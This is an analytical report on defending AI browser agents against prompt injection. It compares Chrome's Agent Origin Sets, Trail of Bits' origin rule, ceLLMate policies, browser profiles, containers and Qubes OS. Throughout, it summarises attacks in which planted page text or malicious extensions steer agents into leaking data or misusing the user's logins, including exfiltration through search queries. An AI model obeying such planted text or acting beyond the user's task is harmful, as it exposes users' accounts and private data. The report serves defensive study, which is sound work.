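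Websites' defenses against similar attacks work less well for browser agents. Websites prevent cross-site scripting by marking users' text so that the browser displays it without running it, but language models have no equally reliable way to mark text that they shouldn't treat as instructions. Websites prevent request forgery by checking that a request came from their own pages, but an agent can pass that check by opening one of those pages and using it as a person would.

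Restricting where an agent can send requests helps less than it might seem. Trail of Bits got data out through search queries and through address lookups for sites on an approved list. These are legitimate channels of the kind Lampson described.

The vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure, so the firm did not name the products. It also gave no success rates. Its evidence therefore shows that the combinations work on real browsers, but not how common they are or whether anyone has fixed them.

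### Whether the conditions are too demanding

For any of these thefts, the attacker must first either plant text that the agent obeys or exploit a bug that gives control of a renderer. OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack, though their demonstration on Atlas did use a simplified injection. Lee and colleagues ran their demonstration on an old version of Chromium with known bugs. None of the three studies reports an attack on real users.

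This objection is fair if the studies are taken to measure how often users lose data, but it is much weaker against the main finding, because compartments exist for cases where something else has already failed. Lee and colleagues found that an agent can undo site isolation's protection against a compromised renderer, so an attacker needs only one bug. According to Trail of Bits, many agentic browsers also run weeks or months behind on Chromium's security patches, which gives attackers longer to use each bug.

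Attackers may not need a browser bug to exploit some products. After Lee and colleagues reported their findings, BrowserOS moved the handling of user prompts to a small server on the user's own computer. The researchers found that an ordinary web page could forge requests to that server without first taking over a renderer.

Researchers have also kept finding prompt injections that work. In June 2026 the security company LayerX got all six AI browsing tools it tested to leak data by making the request seem part of a game, according to *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026). Most of the vendors had not fixed the problem by then. In August another company, Zenity Labs, demonstrated hijacks of Claude in Chrome, Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Edge's Copilot that began when the agent visited a hostile page, according to a news report by Callahan.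 Some vendors declined to issue a fix.

Attackers can also reach an agent through a browser extension. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a technique from September that could manipulate agents in five products, including Chrome and Edge. The technique requires a malicious extension in the user's browser, but the attacker does not need to plant text on a page the agent visits.

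### What later product changes alter

Vendors have made these attacks harder, but not impossible. OpenAI shipped a security update for Atlas's agent in December 2025, before the Washington tests, and the theft still succeeded. According to Fortune (2025), Atlas also has a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and a Watch mode, in which the user must confirm sensitive actions such as payments. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested the agent with the user logged in. Logged-out mode limits the harm even when an injection succeeds, because the agent has no accounts to misuse, but it also rules out most of the errands that people want a browser agent to run.

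The largest reported improvement is in Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in its original evaluation succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the company's additional filters. Anthropic first developed this test for the browser extension's pilot and later ran it on these models in its Cowork software. Newer attacks might succeed more often. Anthropic's safety guidance for the extension also describes an automatic check that blocks actions that look unsafe, and reports that known attack techniques succeeded less than 0.08% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8.

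A rate that low greatly reduces the risk to any one user, but it helps less against an attacker who can reach many agents. If the rate held outside the laboratory, a hostile page that 100,000 agents read could still steer up to 80 of them. Each of those agents could then reach everything its user was logged into, because better resistance does not limit what a successful attack can access.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner's finding therefore still holds for agents that keep the same access, although the models these agents depend on for security have become more resistant to attack. For the finding to no longer hold, developers would have to add a check outside the model, such as limiting each task to certain sites, giving the agent a separate browser profile, or tracking where its data came from.

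Trail of Bits proposes a rule based on such tracking. The browser would list every origin whose content had entered the conversation. The agent could send requests anywhere while the list was empty, only to the listed origin if there was one, and nowhere if there were more. This would stop the thefts between sites, but it would also prevent the agent from emailing the summary of the news article, since after reading the article it could contact only the news site.

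Wang and colleagues built a less strict version for BrowserOS. It labels data with its origin, keeps the labels when the agent rewrites the data, and asks the user before the agent enters the data on a different origin. No unauthorized transfers occurred in their tests, and this version slowed the browser by about 2 to 6%. The user in the Gmail example could approve the transfer and send the email. The protection would then depend on the user reading each prompt, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people who saw frequent permission prompts behaved less securely.

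## Limiting an agent to the sites its task needs

Most tasks involve only a few sites. If the browser can keep an agent on those sites, an attacker who steers the agent while it shops for a kettle cannot use it to reach the user's bank. Google's Agent Origin Sets, Trail of Bits' extended same-origin rule, and the research prototype ceLLMate all try to do this.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find which of two shops sells a certain kettle for less and add it to the cart there. The user is logged in to both shops, webmail and a bank in the same browser. A customer review on the first shop's page contains planted text.

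### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google announced its design in December 2025. As Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains, the model that plans the agent's steps has to read web pages, so planted text may steer it. The design therefore leaves the choice of sites to a separate gating function, which never sees web content. For the kettle, the full design would work like this:

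1. The planning model proposes origins for the task, in this case the two shops.
2. The gating function decides which of them are relevant and sorts them into two sets. The agent may read pages from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. Both shops would probably be writable, since the kettle could end up in either cart.
3. Chrome shows the model content from these origins only. If the first shop's page contains an ad in a frame from another origin, the model does not see the ad.
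4. The planted review tells the agent to open the user's webmail. Because the webmail is in neither set, a checking model first compares it with the user's request, and should refuse.
5. The agent puts the cheaper kettle in the cart. It can pass on what it has read only to writable origins, which here means the two shops.

Chrome keeps separate sets of origins for each session. The agent can also use pages that the user has shared with it, but it still needs approval to add an origin. The same check applies if a page moves to a new origin by itself. Web addresses that the model writes can contain private data, so a fixed rule allows Chrome to open them only if they are already known and public. This should block the leaks through made-up addresses that Trail of Bits demonstrated.

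Another model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each action the planner chooses serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action without the raw page content. Suppose the planted review gets the agent to publish the user's home address in a new review. The origin sets permit this because the shop is writable, but the critic should veto it because the user only asked for a kettle. The planner then has to revise its plan, and after repeated vetoes it can return control to the user.

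Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site on Google's list, signs in with a saved password or completes a purchase. The model never gets direct access to the saved passwords.

### What has shipped in Chrome

Parker reports that the first version tracked only the read-writable set, so it did less than the full design to limit what the agent could read. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Chrome's agent could read frames from other sites.

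Google launched the agent, called auto browse, in the United States in January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). It reached Android phones in August (Dsilva, *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android*, 2026). That month, Berschadski told business customers that Chrome limits an agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task" and that the critic checks its actions (*Future Mode Part 2*, 2026).

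The code that Chromium (2025) has published is less strict by default. When an agent's tab is about to move to a new address, the browser goes through these checks:

1. If an administrator has explicitly allowed or blocked the address, Chrome follows that decision and skips the remaining checks.
2. Chrome looks for the move on its own lists of permitted and forbidden navigations.
3. If neither settles the matter, a move within the same origin goes ahead.
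4. For a different origin, Chrome checks whether the site is sensitive. If so, it asks the user, unless the user has already approved that origin during the task.
5. If the site is not sensitive and the task already has permission to use the origin, the move goes ahead.
6. For any other new origin, Chrome can ask a server, ask the user or simply go ahead.

By default, the last step lets the agent proceed. The Chromium settings also let some of the agent's own requests add an origin to the permitted list. With these defaults, the browser would let an agent move from a shop to an unrelated site that nobody had classed as sensitive. It might also let the agent reach webmail, depending on Google's list.

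These defaults leave it unclear how much of the December design protects users today. Google can change such settings without changing the code, and its servers may check an origin before the browser receives the agent's request. According to comments in the Chromium code, one setting makes Chrome query the server about new origins but only record the response, which would let Google test the gate before relying on it.

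If a tab moves to another origin while Chrome is checking whether the agent may act on the page, the action fails. This prevents the agent from acting on a different site from the one Chrome checked.

In November 2026, Google proposed a permission system to restrict what agents do in Chrome, according to Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026). Agents would work in restricted sessions and need authorization before navigating, clicking or running scripts, according to Qué!'s *Google le pone correa a los agentes IA de Chrome* (2026).

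### A shopping trip under the extended same-origin rule

Trail of Bits proposes a rule that decides where an agent can send requests based on what the agent has already read, without using a model to judge relevance.

The kettle session starts empty, so the agent may open either shop. After it reads the first shop's page, it can contact only that shop. Even if the planted review persuades the agent, it cannot reach the webmail or the bank. But it cannot open the second shop either, so it cannot finish the comparison. If the browser had loaded both pages before the agent read either one, the agent could tell the user which kettle was cheaper. But the session would then contain two origins, and Trail of Bits blocks all requests at that point because it is impossible to tell which origin influenced the model's output. The agent therefore could not put the kettle in either cart.

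Trail of Bits would allow a web search only in an empty session, because search results contain text from many sites and a query can leak data. Afterwards the agent could report the results but not open any of them, so searching for more shops would not help. Files also count as separate origins, so the rule, read literally, would prevent an agent from contacting any shop once the user had attached a shopping list.

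The rule works better if the user can split the task. Two sessions could each read the price at one shop. An ordinary program could compare the two numbers, then start a third session to fill the cart at the cheaper shop. A hostile review could still make a session report a false price, but it could not pass instructions to the next session, as it could if the sessions exchanged free text instead of numbers.

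### ceLLMate's rules for requests

Agent Origin Sets and the extended same-origin rule mostly treat an origin as one unit. ceLLMate can also limit what the agent does within a site, for example by letting it fill a cart but not place an order.

Such a rule is hard to apply to clicks. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *ceLLMate* that a click at the same spot on the screen might open an email or delete it, depending on what is there. When they blocked an open-source agent from going directly to a particular site, it got there through a search engine. ceLLMate therefore checks the resulting HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a site's server, instead of the clicks. The browser generally has to send one to change a cart or delete an email.

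Each site would publish an agent sitemap, which ceLLMate would use to identify what a request does. The sitemap lists the site's security-relevant requests under names such as ViewCart, UpdateCart and PlaceOrder. The site's developers, or someone else the user trusts, would then write policies that allow, forbid or set conditions on these actions. For example, a policy might allow PlaceOrder only below a certain total.

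The kettle task would go as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's request and lists the sites it names. If the user asks for a kettle without naming a shop, the agent gets no access.
2. For each shop, the model reads descriptions of the available policies and picks the fewest that the task needs. Here it should let the agent view products and change the cart, but not place an order. The model sees no web pages, so the planted review cannot influence its choice.
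3. The user reviews the policies and approves them. They then stay fixed unless the user changes them.
4. A browser extension checks every request the agent causes. Adding the kettle to the cart passes, while placing an order or opening the webmail fails.

If the user wants the agent to buy something, a limit of $50 per order would still allow two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count orders. Some shops show the cart total on the page but don't include it in the request, so the extension reads it with a script inside the page. The agent has to work slowly enough for the total to update. An attacker who took over the renderer could presumably falsify what the script reports, as in the attacks on extensions that Lee and colleagues described. Meng and colleagues assume that the browser has not been compromised.

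### How ceLLMate performed

Meng and colleagues tested enforcement on GitLab, a site where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. They took two user tasks from an existing benchmark, one to comment on a reported problem and one to upvote it. The benchmark's planted text rarely succeeded against the models they tried, so they replaced the agent with 12 scripts that directly carried out the attackers' goals, such as stealing access tokens or deleting projects. This simulated an agent completely under an attacker's control. ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks.

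This is good evidence that the extension enforces its policies, but every attack tested required an action that the policies forbade. Meng and colleagues left out the benchmark's attacks on Reddit, where the harmful step was usually to post a comment. A policy that let the agent comment would not have stopped those attacks.

ceLLMate added little delay. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without it, 7.25% longer with a sitemap of 100 entries, and 15% longer with 300. Agents usually spend much more time waiting for their language model. The extension used about 25 MB of memory.

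A separate test measured how well three models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) chose policies. An answer counted as correct only if it included every policy the task needed and no others. For some policies, the model also had to extract a value from the request, such as a spending limit.

| Kind of site | Tasks | Correct policies | Correct policies and values |
|---|---|---|---|
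| Retail | 149 | 97–99% | 81–97% of 32 tasks |
| Travel | 36 | 94–100% | 100% of 5 tasks |
| Version control, such as GitHub | 24 | 96–100% | Not applicable |

Some mistakes gave the agent too much access, such as permissions for optional settings that the user had not mentioned. Others gave it too little, such as permission to create a list but not rename it. One model confused a wish list with a shopping cart. In a separate test with tasks that named one to three sites, the models identified the right sites 93 to 100% of the time.

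Newer models may do better, but real requests may be harder. The researchers wrote the policies themselves and reworded vague tasks to make them specific. A missing permission can stop a task, but they did not measure how often an agent could still finish its work under the chosen policies.

The larger obstacle is that ceLLMate needs websites to cooperate. The researchers built GitLab's sitemap by hand from 51 of its functions and compared the work to writing technical documentation. Where a sitemap is incomplete, ceLLMate adds no protection. It also does not check WebSockets, persistent connections that many sites use for live updates.

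### Harm inside the boundary

The three designs treat the kettle session quite differently. The table assumes Google's full design and a correct ceLLMate sitemap.

| Can the agent do this? | Agent Origin Sets | Extended same-origin rule | ceLLMate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the second shop after reading the first | Yes | No | Yes |
| Put the kettle in the cart after reading both shops | Yes | No | Yes |
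| Open the user's webmail | Only if the gate errs | No | Only if the approved policies are too broad |
| Publish the user's address as a review on the first shop | Yes, unless the critic objects | Yes, if it has read only that shop | Only if the approved policies include writing reviews |

In the last row, the attacker never needs to leave the shop, and the Instagram attack by Trail of Bits also stayed within one site. Google seems aware of this danger, since its automated tests prioritize attacks planted in social media posts and ads. But its origin sets cannot separate a hostile post from the user's own data on the same site, so protection against these attacks depends on the critic, the other detection tools and the user.

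ceLLMate can do more here because its policies can distinguish reading a review from writing one. But some tasks need the dangerous action. An agent that may comment on GitLab can post anything in a comment, including private text it has read elsewhere on the site, because ceLLMate does not inspect the content or track where it came from.

Trail of Bits suggests that CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, could eventually fill this gap. CaMeL labels each piece of data with its sources and permitted recipients, then checks the labels before any tool runs. It could allow the user's address in a delivery form but not in a public review, if someone had written a policy that distinguished the two. Google says CaMeL partly inspired its critic, which judges actions with a model instead of written policies.

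### Broad tasks and mistaken gates

Limiting an agent to the sites its task needs gives little protection when the task is broad. Berschadski suggests that finance staff could have an agent log in to several billing platforms, collect the invoices and reconcile them. Even a perfect gate would have to allow every platform, so text planted in one supplier's invoice could steer the agent while it had access to all the others. Using a separate session for each platform would limit the damage.

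The same problem arises if the user keeps a shopping list in email and asks the agent to order the items on it. Meng and colleagues use a task like this as an example, and their system correctly allows both the mailbox and the shop. But the agent can then reach private mail and any text that strangers have planted in messages, even though the system has worked as intended. A policy that let the agent open only the message with the list would help, but the mail provider would have to offer one.

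With narrower tasks, the danger is that a model draws the boundary in the wrong place. The chance of a mistake rises with the number of sites. If a model chooses the right policies for a site 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a three-site task entirely right about 86% of the time. Some of these errors only stop the agent from working and don't help an attacker. Users of ceLLMate may also catch errors if they read the policies before approving them.

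Google has published no error rates for its gate or its critic. Hiding web content from them is a sensible precaution, because an attacker then has to go through the planner. If planted text steered the planner 1% of the time and the gate wrongly approved 2% of irrelevant origins, the attack would get through 0.02% of the time, assuming the two failures were independent. The failures may not be independent, because the planner and the critic are both built on Gemini and could share weaknesses, and an attacker can register a domain name that sounds relevant to the task. The critic also has less context than the planner, which makes it harder to tell an unusual but legitimate step from a hostile one.

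Trail of Bits' rule avoids these errors because it doesn't depend on judging what a task needs. For the same reason, it cannot allow the second shop while blocking the webmail.

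## Browser profiles and containers

Another way to keep the shopping agent out of the user's webmail is to run it in a browser profile, browser container or separate operating system account where the user has never logged in to webmail. If planted text then sends the agent to the webmail site, the agent gets a login page. This protection doesn't depend on a model judging whether webmail is relevant to buying a kettle.

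### What each compartment keeps apart

A browser container is a set of tabs with its own cookies and site storage inside one profile. Mozilla's *Security/Contextual Identity Project/Containers* explains that Firefox extends the idea of an origin to include the container, so when it compares the origins of two pages, it also checks which container each page is in. If example.com sets a cookie in the Shopping container, it can't read that cookie from the Banking container, so the user can be logged in to the site in one and logged out in the other.

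Mozilla intended containers partly as a defense against request forgery. Suppose a user logs in to a bank only in the Banking container, then clicks a hostile link on Facebook in another container. The link sends the bank a request without the bank's cookies, so the attack fails.

Each browser profile keeps its own data in a folder on the user's disk. *User Profiles* (Somé and Durumeric, 2025) lists cookies, passwords, history, extensions, permission to use the camera, and any root certificates the user has added among the contents. Root certificates determine whom the browser trusts to vouch for a website's identity.

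Each operating-system account has its own home directory, which holds that account's browser profiles. Programs running under one account normally can't read another account's private files.

| | Firefox containers | Browser profiles | System accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies and logins | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Site storage and caches | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| History and bookmarks | Shared | Separate | Separate |
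| Saved passwords | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Extensions | Shared | Separate | Separate, unless installed for everyone |
| Certificates and exceptions | Shared | Separate, except those from the operating system | Separate, except those for the whole computer |
| The user's files | Shared | Shared | Separate, except shared folders |

The profile column assumes that sync is off. Sync can copy saved passwords elsewhere, and it probably contributed to the 2023 breach of the login company Okta.

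Shared extensions matter if the agent is an extension. According to MDN's *contextualIdentities*, Firefox lets extensions list, create and remove containers. An answer on Stack Exchange's *Firefox containers vs profiles* notes that containers do not restrict extensions. An agent started from a tab in the Shopping container would therefore not necessarily stay there.

### What Firefox containers still share

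According to Mozilla's list, the data that containers share on purpose includes saved passwords, saved form entries and the browser's record of which sites require an encrypted connection. Sharing that record makes sense for security, since a rule learned in one container protects the user in all of them. Mozilla said it had not yet separated history, bookmarks or the exceptions users make for sites with invalid certificates.

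Saved passwords are the most serious risk when an agent uses the browser. A container may be logged out of the bank while the browser still offers to fill in the bank's password. An agent that can press the login button could then log in and undo the separation without seeing the password.

When containers were still an experiment, Mozilla was working on separating the second group and expected technical and design problems with each item. Almost a decade later, in July 2026, it built a preview of containers into Firefox 153. Firefox had previously relied on an add-on for the full feature. Mozilla's *Experience Better Browsing* promises separate cookies and ad tracking but does not mention history, bookmarks, passwords or certificate exceptions. In replies to alanmbyrne's *Containers now available in Firefox 153*, a Mozilla employee's request for feedback, one user preferred containers to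 profiles because containers share bookmarks and history. Another wanted the option to keep both within a container. The old list therefore still seems fairly accurate, at least for history and bookmarks.

The built-in version also lacks some of the add-on's features. One user in the thread missed the option to make a site always open in a particular container. Without that option, the separation depends on the user choosing the right container each time.

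### Brave's "convenience feature"

Brave, a browser based on Chromium, added containers in desktop version 1.92 in July 2026. Brave describes them as "best understood as a convenience feature", useful for staying logged in to two social media accounts or testing a website as two users.

Containers date from a time when an advertiser embedded on many sites could read the same cookie on all of them, and they limited this tracking. Brave now uses storage partitioning, which gives an embedded advertiser different storage on each site, and Firefox's Total Cookie Protection does much the same. Mozilla still recommends containers as an addition because Total Cookie Protection does not separate tabs on the same domain. For example, Google can connect a user's Gmail tab with a Google Shopping tab unless they are in different containers.

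Brave's description is reasonable for tracking, but it understates what containers could do for an agent. Storage partitioning keeps the storage for a bank's page separate from the storage for a bank frame embedded on another site. If a steered agent opens the bank's site in a new tab, the bank still gets its usual cookies and the user is logged in. A container with no bank login would keep the agent out of the account, as long as the agent couldn't leave the container or use a saved password.

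### Leaks between separated sessions

Even when a browser separates everything a site can store, sites still share the browser itself. *Pool-Party* (Snyder, Karami and colleagues, 2021) examines the limits that browsers place on resources such as network connections. If all sites draw on one pool, a page can change how much of the pool is left, and a cooperating page on another site can detect the change. By repeating this, the two pages can pass a message that the browser was supposed to block. This is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973.

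The researchers used these pools to send a 35-bit number, long enough to give everyone on Earth a different one. This took 0.6 seconds in Chrome and Edge, even with their strictest partitioning settings, and worked in all 100 trials. In Firefox it took 7 seconds, and the number arrived intact 71% of the time. Firefox also let a page in a private window exchange data with a page in an ordinary window, so the two sites could work out that the same person was using both.

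Apple and Brave fixed the flaws in their browsers that Snyder and colleagues had demonstrated. Google and Mozilla planned fixes but had not made them when the study was published. A complete fix would give each site its own share of every limited resource. Snyder and colleagues also identified other shared resources that might leak in the same way.

Fingerprint's *We found a stable Firefox identifier linking all your private Tor identities* describes a more recent leak, in how Firefox listed the databases that a site had stored during private browsing. The order of the list depended on data shared by the whole browser process, so unrelated sites could see the same order and use it to recognize the browser, even if they were not open at the same time. With 16 databases there are 16! possible orders, or about 44 bits of information.

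This identifier lasted until the user fully restarted Firefox, even if they had closed every private window. In Tor Browser, an anonymity browser based on Firefox, it also survived the "New Identity" command, which is meant to prevent sites from linking a user's activity before and after the command. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 150 in April 2026, and the Tor Project followed with Tor Browser 15.0.10, according to ThaiCERT's *CVE-2026-6770 Vulnerability Found in Firefox and Tor Browser*.

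Records of earlier visits can leak too. Until version 64, Chrome's private windows shared the list of sites requiring encryption with ordinary windows, according to Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*. A page could probe that list by measuring how long certain items took to load. Firefox containers share an equivalent list by design.

These leaks reveal who is browsing or where they have been, but none gives an attacker the user's cookies or inbox. They are serious for someone who relies on a compartment for anonymity, and much less so for an agent, whose compartment is mainly meant to keep the user's logins out of reach.

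### Agents without the user's logins

When a user turns on AI browsing in Brave, the browser creates a separate profile for the agent. According to Brave, cookies, logins, caches and other site data do not pass between this profile and the user's regular one. By May 2026, the feature was available for testing in all of Brave's release channels, but users had to turn it on in the experimental settings.

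Brave's agent can't open the browser's settings, pages without an encrypted connection, or sites that Google's Safe Browsing service has flagged. A second model checks the agent's actions against the user's request without receiving web pages directly. Brave decided against asking permission for each new site because, in its experience, frequent prompts teach people to ignore them.

OpenAI's Atlas browser took a similar approach with its logged-out mode. The agent did not use existing cookies and was not logged in to the user's accounts unless the user specifically approved it, according to *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. At launch, OpenAI recommended this mode in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) as a way to reduce the harm from planted instructions, which it did not expect its safeguards to stop every time. OpenAI later retired the browser, with August 9, 2026 as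 its last day, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*.

Both designs keep the agent out of the user's accounts, where an attack could do the most damage. The Washington researchers' attack, which stole data from a frame, would also yield less, because a frame from the webmail site would contain no mail.

The attacker can still reach whatever the session holds, including the conversation, any document the user attached, and details such as a home address given for a delivery. Brave also lets AI browsing use its assistant's memories of the user's preferences, if the user has turned them on. The attacker can also steer the agent into returning false results, such as a recommendation for the attacker's shop. A browser on the user's own computer connects through the user's network, so it may be able to open an office site that accepts any connection from inside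 the building. Brave's ban on unencrypted pages should block some of these sites, but not all.

### Logging in again

A logged-out agent can compare kettle prices, but it usually can't reorder last month's groceries or find an invoice in the user's email. Once the user logs in for such a task, the agent's profile holds a login that an attacker can use. The profile normally outlasts the task, so the login is still there during the next one.

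Suppose a user gives an agent three tasks, each in a new conversation.

| Task | Login the user adds | Accounts within reach if the profile is kept | Accounts within reach if each task gets a new profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a kettle | Shop | 1 | 1 |
| Find an invoice | Webmail | 2 | 1 |
| Summarize a public forum thread | None | 2 | 0 |

The forum thread is the most likely of the three to contain planted text, and the task doesn't require an account. But if the agent uses the kept profile, a hostile post could direct it to the user's mail. Starting a new conversation doesn't help, because the browser keeps the logins.

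Current products keep logins between sessions. Brave keeps its AI profile when the user closes the window, and the user has to clear the data or delete the profile by hand. OpenAI's replacement for Atlas includes a cloud browser that runs on a remote computer and does not use the cookies, saved passwords or open tabs on the user's own device. The user signs in through a form that the model can't see. But the login remains available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. In *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, Voorhees (2026) signed in to two sites on an iPhone and found that the agent could also use those logins when Voorhees worked from a Mac.

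If the password is hidden from the model, an attacker who manipulates the agent can't make it reveal the password. But while the agent is logged in, the attacker can use the account through the agent without the password. By default, OpenAI's cloud browser asks the user before it opens a new site and before actions such as payments. These checks limit what the agent does with its logins, but the user can turn off the site prompts.

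A separate browser can quickly end up with the user's logins. The built-in browser in Anthropic's Cowork starts without them, but when it first opens, it offers to import cookies from the user's regular browser. According to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, every site on the import list is selected in advance, although banking, email and sign-in services are labeled and listed first. A user who accepts the list without changes gives the agent access to nearly the same accounts as the regular browser would. Claude still asks before acting on a site for the first time, and it blocks some high-risk sites.

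Later Cowork sessions on that computer can use both imported and newly added logins. Imports are on by default for most business customers. Company administrators can turn them off, but Anthropic says cookies already imported stay until they expire or the user clears them. Anthropic strongly advises against using the browser for tasks involving financial accounts, medical information or other people's personal data.

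The user could avoid much of this buildup by clearing the profile after each task, but would then have to log in again each time. Giving the agent its own account on a site, such as a shop account with no saved card, would limit the harm even while the agent is logged in. A new profile can't limit the harm in this way, because logging in to the user's main account from a clean profile still gives access to the same data.

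Some products also let the user skip the separate browser. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends a Chrome extension when a task needs the user's existing logins or open tabs. The agent then handles private data without a separate browser to limit the damage if something goes wrong.

### Malicious software in the same account

A profile protects against websites and against an agent that can only use the browser. It offers little protection against a malicious program on the same computer, because the operating system lets a program read and change the files of the person who runs it, including every profile in that person's account.

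Somé and Durumeric examined how browsers protect profile folders from other programs. Firefox encrypted saved passwords but not cookies, and Chromium-based browsers encrypted both, but the researchers got around the encryption in each. A program that could write to the folder could also add malicious extensions, change which websites could use the camera, or install root certificates that let an attacker intercept encrypted traffic. Safari was less affected, partly because macOS restricts which programs can open certain folders.

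Chromium-based browsers let a website read and write a folder if the user grants permission, except for folders on a list of sensitive ones. Researchers found gaps in the list and a way around it, so a website could sometimes get access to a sensitive folder. To see whether people would take the steps such an attack needs, they asked volunteers to download a questionnaire and upload their answers, offering several methods. Of the 38 who gave valid responses, half took those steps. Google agreed to add the missing folders to the list, and Chromium now checks a folder's true location before granting access.

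Browser makers disagree about how much responsibility they have for protecting profile files. Chromium excludes attacks by software running as the user from its threat model, because such software could replace the browser itself. Vivaldi told the researchers that protecting files was the operating system's job. Mozilla was more open to encrypting further parts of the profile but raised concerns about speed and where to keep the keys.

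Chromium is right about an attacker who can run any program as the user. Encrypting the whole profile, as Somé and Durumeric propose, would not stop that attacker for long, and their prototype left the profile readable while the browser was open. Encryption would help against an attacker with less access, such as a website that can open one folder or a program that copies files to use on another computer. The study cites malicious software packages that stole cookies, passwords and entire profiles.

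How well a browser profile isolates an agent depends on the agent's tools. The agent in Atlas could not run code in the browser, download files or open other programs, so its logged-out mode was a real restriction. A coding agent with a command line that runs in the user's account without a sandbox can read the cookies in the user's regular browser profile, even if it uses a clean one itself. An attacker who steers the agent could get it to copy those cookies or install a program that does.

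A separate system account puts the user's files out of the agent's reach. Chromium recommends one for each person who shares a computer, and the same arrangement works for an agent. To reach those files, malicious software in the agent's account would need a folder that the user had shared, an administrator's password or a flaw in the operating system. It could still use every login stored in the agent's account.

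## Virtual machines as desktop compartments

Two accounts on one computer share an operating system, so a flaw in that system can expose both. Virtual machines avoid this because each runs its own operating system. Qubes OS, a free desktop system, divides a whole computer into virtual machines. Its developers have published a bulletin for each significant security flaw since 2011, so its security record is unusually open to study.

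### How Qubes OS divides a computer

Qubes runs on Xen, an open-source hypervisor, and calls its virtual machines qubes. A user might have one qube for work, one for shopping and one for banking. Windows from all the qubes share one desktop, and the color of a window's border shows which qube it belongs to.

| Part | What it does | What an attacker gains by taking it over |
|---|---|---|
| Xen | Keeps the machines apart | The whole computer |
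| dom0, the administrative machine | Manages the other machines and draws the desktop | The whole computer |
| sys-net | Runs the network hardware | The traffic it carries, and a position from which to attack qubes connected to it |
| sys-usb | Runs the USB hardware | Data from USB devices |
| An ordinary qube | Holds one activity's programs and files | That activity's files and logins |
| A disposable qube | Runs one task, then disappears | Whatever the task used |

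Network and USB hardware handle data from outside, so Qubes keeps their drivers out of dom0, which has no network connection. A user can also run several network machines. An attacker who took over one could not use it to attack qubes that connect through another or have no network connection.

Qubes exchange files and requests through a small policy layer called qrexec. If a program in the shopping qube tries to send a file to the work qube, qrexec checks rules stored in dom0, which can allow the transfer, forbid it or require the user's approval.

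Qubes OS's *Security-critical code* lists the components that could compromise the system if an attacker broke them. Together they contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code, compared with tens of millions in Windows, macOS or an ordinary Linux system. The list includes Xen and several other components from outside the project, which the developers admit they trust more or less "blindly" because they lack the resources to audit them thoroughly.

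### What one qube leaves exposed

Qubes does not isolate programs in the same qube from one another. According to Qubes OS's *Security design goals*, an attacker can compromise a buggy browser in a qube just as easily as on ordinary Linux, but doesn't gain access to the programs and data in the other qubes.

A separate qube would help with the coding agent that could read the cookies in its user's regular browser profile. The agent could still read everything in its own qube, but the banking cookies would be in another. A disposable qube would also prevent leftover logins, because a login made during one task would disappear with the qube.

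Like any virtual machine, a qube doesn't stop planted text from steering the agent inside it, so an attacker can still misuse any account the agent is logged in to within that qube.

Tasks that span several qubes are harder, such as having an agent find an invoice in the mail qube and pay it from the banking qube. The user could copy the invoice across manually, or put both logins in one qube and give up the separation. Running the agent in dom0 would be worse, because an attacker who steered it could then reach every qube. Browser agents undermine site isolation in much the same way.

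Many qubes also share a base system, which they can read but not change, so a malicious program in it would run in all of them. The Qubes developers accept that they have to trust some suppliers, chiefly the Fedora Project, which makes a version of Linux. If the programs inside the qubes had backdoors, only qubes with no network connection would be somewhat trustworthy.

### The public record from 2011 to 2025

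*Qubes OS Security in the Public Record* (De Gregorio, 2026) analyzes the 109 bulletins that Qubes published between May 2011 and August 2025. Of these, 87 (79.8%) concerned Xen, processors or other components from outside the project. The other 22 concerned Qubes' own code, such as qrexec and the software that displays windows. De Gregorio used fixed rules to sort the bulletins by title, then read 30 in full and disagreed with the rules' main label only once.

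Xen had also published 464 advisories of its own by late January 2026, of which 113 affected the security of Qubes. Qubes is often unaffected because it doesn't use the faulty feature. The count of 113 also excludes flaws that only let an attacker crash or stall the computer.

Of the 87 bulletins about outside components, 23 concerned microcode or transient execution attacks such as Spectre. Microcode is updatable code inside a processor, and manufacturers often change it to block these attacks. All 23 date from 2018 or later, and they make up almost a third of the bulletins since then.

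The rate of bulletins nearly tripled at the start of 2015 but showed no significant trend from 2018 to 2025. The counts in this table come from the Qubes OS bulletin list, except the last, which comes from the numbering of later bulletins.

| Year | Bulletins |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9 |
| 2019 | 11 |
| 2020 | 7 |
| 2021 | 11 |
| 2022 | 13 |
| 2023 | 11 |
| 2024 | 8 |
| 2025 | 3 |
| 2026, to late November | 16 |

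The flat period seems to have ended in 2026, which already has more bulletins than any earlier year. De Gregorio compared several ways of forecasting the next year's count, and none clearly beat the average of the previous three years. For 2026, that average would have been about seven bulletins.

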